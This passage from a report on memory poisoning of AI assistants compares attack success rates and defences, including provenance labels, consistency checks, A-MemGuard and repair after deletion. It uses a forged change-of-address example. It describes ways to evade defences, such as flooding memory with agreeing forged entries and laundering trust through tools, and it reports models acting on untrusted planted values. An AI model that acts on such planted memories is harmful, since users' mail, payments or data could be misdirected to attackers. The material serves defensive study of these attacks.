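| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.93% | 65.44% | 64.17% | 66.94% | 64.53% |
| GPT-4o | 95.02% | 54.67% | 53.05% | 55.62% | 55.93% |
| GPT-5 | 97.12% | 66.87% | 62.65% | 69.22% | 70.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.42% | 65.78% | 64.60% | 65.03% | 69.86% |
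| Average | 94.40% | 62.55% | 60.56% | 63.82% | 63.85% |

Of the ten models tested, all now old, GPT-5 had both the highest clean accuracy and the highest corruption rate, so being good at using memory didn't protect it from bad memories. On average, tool results and other agents caused only about three percentage points more corruption than user input, and GLM4-32B showed the opposite pattern.

The corruption rate rose from 45.37% for L1 to 51.73% for L2 and 76.72% for L3. Across storage methods, the rate ranged from 56.58% when memory split text into separate facts to 67.91% when it kept whole passages.

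In another test with Mem0 and MemGPT, Gao and colleagues increased the number of background records from 50 to 500. The corruption rate fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, but was still 39–44% with 500 records. Clean accuracy fell too, by 1 to 8 points, probably because useful memories also became harder to find.

### How MemPoison's defences compare

| Defence | How it works | Clean accuracy | Corruption rate | L1 | L2 | L3 |
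|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saves everything | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds statistically unusual | 61.28% | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Source weighting | Ranks entries from less trusted sources lower at retrieval | 93.98% | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Novelty filter | Rejects entries that look unlike existing memory | 94.02% | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
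| PromptGuard | Rejects entries that look like injected instructions | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| Memory sanitization | Removes suspicious wording, then checks the remaining risk | 92.98% | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Consistency check | Rejects entries that appear to overwrite trusted memory | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Model as judge | Asks a language model whether the entry is safe to save | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
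| Combination | Uses source weighting, the novelty filter and the consistency check | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The combination did best at every level. Source weighting helped most with L2, because an L2 attack usually fails if the agent doesn't retrieve all the pieces. It barely affected L3, where a single record is enough. L3 records are also hard to catch when they are saved, because they look harmless until the right situation arises.

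The clean accuracy figures may understate how much these defences reduce an assistant's usefulness. The harmless runs contain only background records, which the consistency check and the novelty filter admit automatically, so they don't show how often the two reject a true update. In a separate test by Gao and colleagues, a control that rejected every new entry had a corruption rate of 3.70%, but it completed only 2.20% of requests that depended on a legitimate update.

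The formula for the consistency check shows what could happen to a true change of address:

risk = 0.45 × word overlap + 0.35 × mismatch + 0.20 × update wording

The mismatch term is 1 if a detail such as an email address differs from trusted memory, and the last term is 1 if the text uses a word such as "update" or "replace". An email that uses such a word to announce Dana's new address scores 0.55 before any overlap with the old entry is counted. The check rejects anything above 0.58, so a 7% overlap is enough to get the email rejected. The score would be the same whether Dana or an attacker wrote it.

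### Comparing memories with each other

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, a research defence that compares the memories an agent has retrieved. It works out the line of reasoning that each memory leads to, measures how far each line diverges from the others, and filters out the outliers. For example, if four records of past payments include a check of the account number and a fifth skips it, the fifth diverges from the rest. A-MemGuard also stores the mistakes it finds as "lessons" for later actions.

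*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces speed by about 15%. But the survey describes A-MemGuard as checking memories before they are saved, which conflicts with the account that it checks them at retrieval, so the 95% figure calls for some caution.

Torres and colleagues object that this method doesn't suit memories of facts, because isolated facts don't provide lines of reasoning to compare. An assistant may have only one entry for Dana's address. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to its own tests and had to skip the check when there was only one record. If the assistant has an old and a new address, there is no majority, and if several older entries agree, a correct new address looks like the outlier.

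An attacker can also create a false majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that add only a few entries, but fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other.

### A true change of address from an outsider

Suppose Dana really has changed address and tells the user by email. A provenance label would mark the new address as coming from outside, just as it would mark a false one. The user can tell from the label that the address needs checking, but not whether it is correct.

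Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this with a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions. In each run, the user stated 20 details directly, such as a supplier's bank account, and another 15 true details arrived only in outside documents. Thirty hostile items arrived the same way. Motwani compared three conditions:

- **No defence:** Entries have no record of their source.
- **Labels:** The model sees whether each entry is trusted and where it came from, but can use any of them.
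- **Enforcement:** Software outside the model also blocks actions based on an outside entry until the user confirms it. Once confirmed, the value counts as the user's own statement.

The simulated user always confirmed true values and confirmed hostile ones 10% of the time. The last three columns come from runs without an attacker.

| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence | Labels | Enforcement | Requests completed correctly without asking: no defence | Labels | Enforcement |
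|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Llama often acted on entries labeled untrusted. Enforcement, which doesn't depend on the model's caution, worked on all six. Llama's remaining 5% came from the user's mistaken approvals, and it rose to 15% when the user approved half of the bad values.

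With enforcement, the assistant had to ask the user about each true detail from outside once, the first time an action depended on it. Those 15 exchanges made up 14% of the 105 requests with a known right answer, so every model ended at 86%. The assistant would therefore ask about Dana's address once and then remember the answer.

The result depends on the user always knowing the correct answer. Motwani points out that a real user might look for the answer in the same email and read the attacker's value back to the assistant. The user needs a separate check, such as calling Dana on a known number. The texts in this test were also simple and were not written to get around the defence.

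*PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter form of confirmation. The user sees the exact content of an untrusted entry, and accepting it creates a new trusted copy. The original stays untrusted, so a later process can't just relabel it as trusted.

A system could avoid these questions by ranking outside entries lower, but it is hard to set the right penalty. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false statements to a memory benchmark, about 1.2% of the stored text. The system's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 0.850 to 0.300. Its ranking adds a similarity score and a trust score, each multiplied by a weight, so an outside entry can still outrank a trusted one if it resembles the question closely enough:

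required lead in similarity = 0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight

With the system's original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the required lead was 0.175. The false statements had a lead of 0.32, so the penalty made almost no difference, and accuracy was 0.317. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the required lead to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475. But when the true answers came from outside and there was no attack, the same weights reduced accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042, because the system never retrieved those answers. Karunanidhi instead suggests limiting how much of the context outside entries can fill, but hasn't tested this.

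### Whether a summary can keep its sources' labels

A summary can keep the labels of its sources if the software, not the model, attaches them. The simplest rule, as in FIDES, gives the summary the lowest trust level of anything in it. This is safe, but it can label the user's own statements as untrusted when they are summarized together with untrusted content.

In Motwani's test with labels alone, after the user supplied a detail, the system merged it with outside entries on the same subject. The merged entry became untrusted, so a careful model asked the user again. With Gemini, 80 of the 155 exchanges concerned something the user had already answered. With enforcement, the system never merged trusted and untrusted entries, and the repeated questions disappeared.

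If the label is lost, the summary's text doesn't reveal the problem, because *MemLineage* (2026) notes that a summary of poisoned text is a genuine summary by the agent and looks just like a harmless one. *MemLineage* therefore records which earlier entries each new memory came from and how much each contributed. Labeling the whole session is simpler, but it also marks true facts as untrusted if the assistant read an outside document in that session.

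Gao and colleagues' source weighting assigns 0.4 to a tool result but 0.9 to a session summary, so information from the tool result can unintentionally gain trust when the summary repeats it.

A tool can also hide where text came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that limits how much it trusts each source. Every attack succeeded when poisoned text took on the trust level of the trusted tool that delivered it, and none succeeded when the text kept the label of its original source. The limit also made the system reject a true correction from a less trusted source.

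### Storing facts but never instructions

An assistant could save facts from outside sources but refuse to save instructions from them. This would block a rule that adds a hidden recipient to every report, and users could still set their own standing instructions.

A ban on storing instructions in memory wouldn't stop Dana's false address, because it is stored as a fact. In Motwani's test without a defence, standing instructions to copy material elsewhere never worked on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but false values for details the user hadn't supplied worked in 86% of cases. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 0% and 62%. Current models already resist many planted instructions, so the ban would leave the more successful attack in place.

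The system Karunanidhi tested screens text before saving it. It caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test but refused none of the 360 false statements. A better filter for instructions wouldn't keep false statements out of memory.

The restriction has to cover how the assistant uses a remembered fact. An unconfirmed address can appear in a draft for the user to check, but it shouldn't determine where the assistant sends a contract. This applies the integrity rule from information-flow control to memory. Some models already follow this rule when memory entries are labeled. When only untrusted entries were available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them for 74 of 156 drafts but for none of 275 actions.

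### Expiry and limits on retrieval

Expiry limits how long a hostile entry stays in memory, where a later request could trigger it. In Motwani's test, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, while the triggering request could come up to 40 sessions later. But true facts expired too, and with the defence enforced, the needed detail was missing for 1–4% of requests to Sonnet, Gemini and Llama, compared with none without a defence.

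Another approach gradually lowers an entry's trust score with age. Sunil and colleagues proposed this for their hospital assistant and found that the cut-off needs careful adjustment, because a strict one can block every entry and a loose one misses subtle attacks. Age is also a poor guide to whether an entry is true, since an attacker's new address for Dana would have lost less trust than the correct one saved a year earlier.

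*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a memory entry with a signed record of its source, an information-flow label, an expiry date and limits on retrieval, such as a ban on use in other sessions. Limits by subject could keep a note from a recipe page out of the user's tax work. They wouldn't help with Dana's address, because the address belongs to the task of sending her mail.

### Deletion and repair

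As *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, deleting a memory can leave copies in logs, summaries, search indexes and saved procedures. A system can't find them all unless it recorded which entries came from which.

At the end of each run, Motwani deleted everything linked to the hostile documents. With labels, this removed every hostile item the agents had saved, but without them 67–93% remained because the agents' notes didn't record their sources.

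*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair memory entries that depended on a deleted source. The system withdraws them all, rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and makes the new versions available only after checking them. In tests with a complete record of how entries influenced each other, this reduced exposure to invalid memories from 69.8–94.3% to 0%.

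Gao and colleagues found that deleting the hostile records and repeating the request restored the correct answer in more than 90% of cases that had gone wrong. They knew exactly which records to delete, which a user normally wouldn't. Deleting the right records isn't always enough, however. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example in which the agent still had the wrong answer after three poisoned memories were removed. It recovered only after the system also reran the affected steps.

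Repair can also remove too much. Motwani's labels cover whole sessions, so deleting everything linked to a hostile email would also delete any accurate information the assistant noted in the same session.
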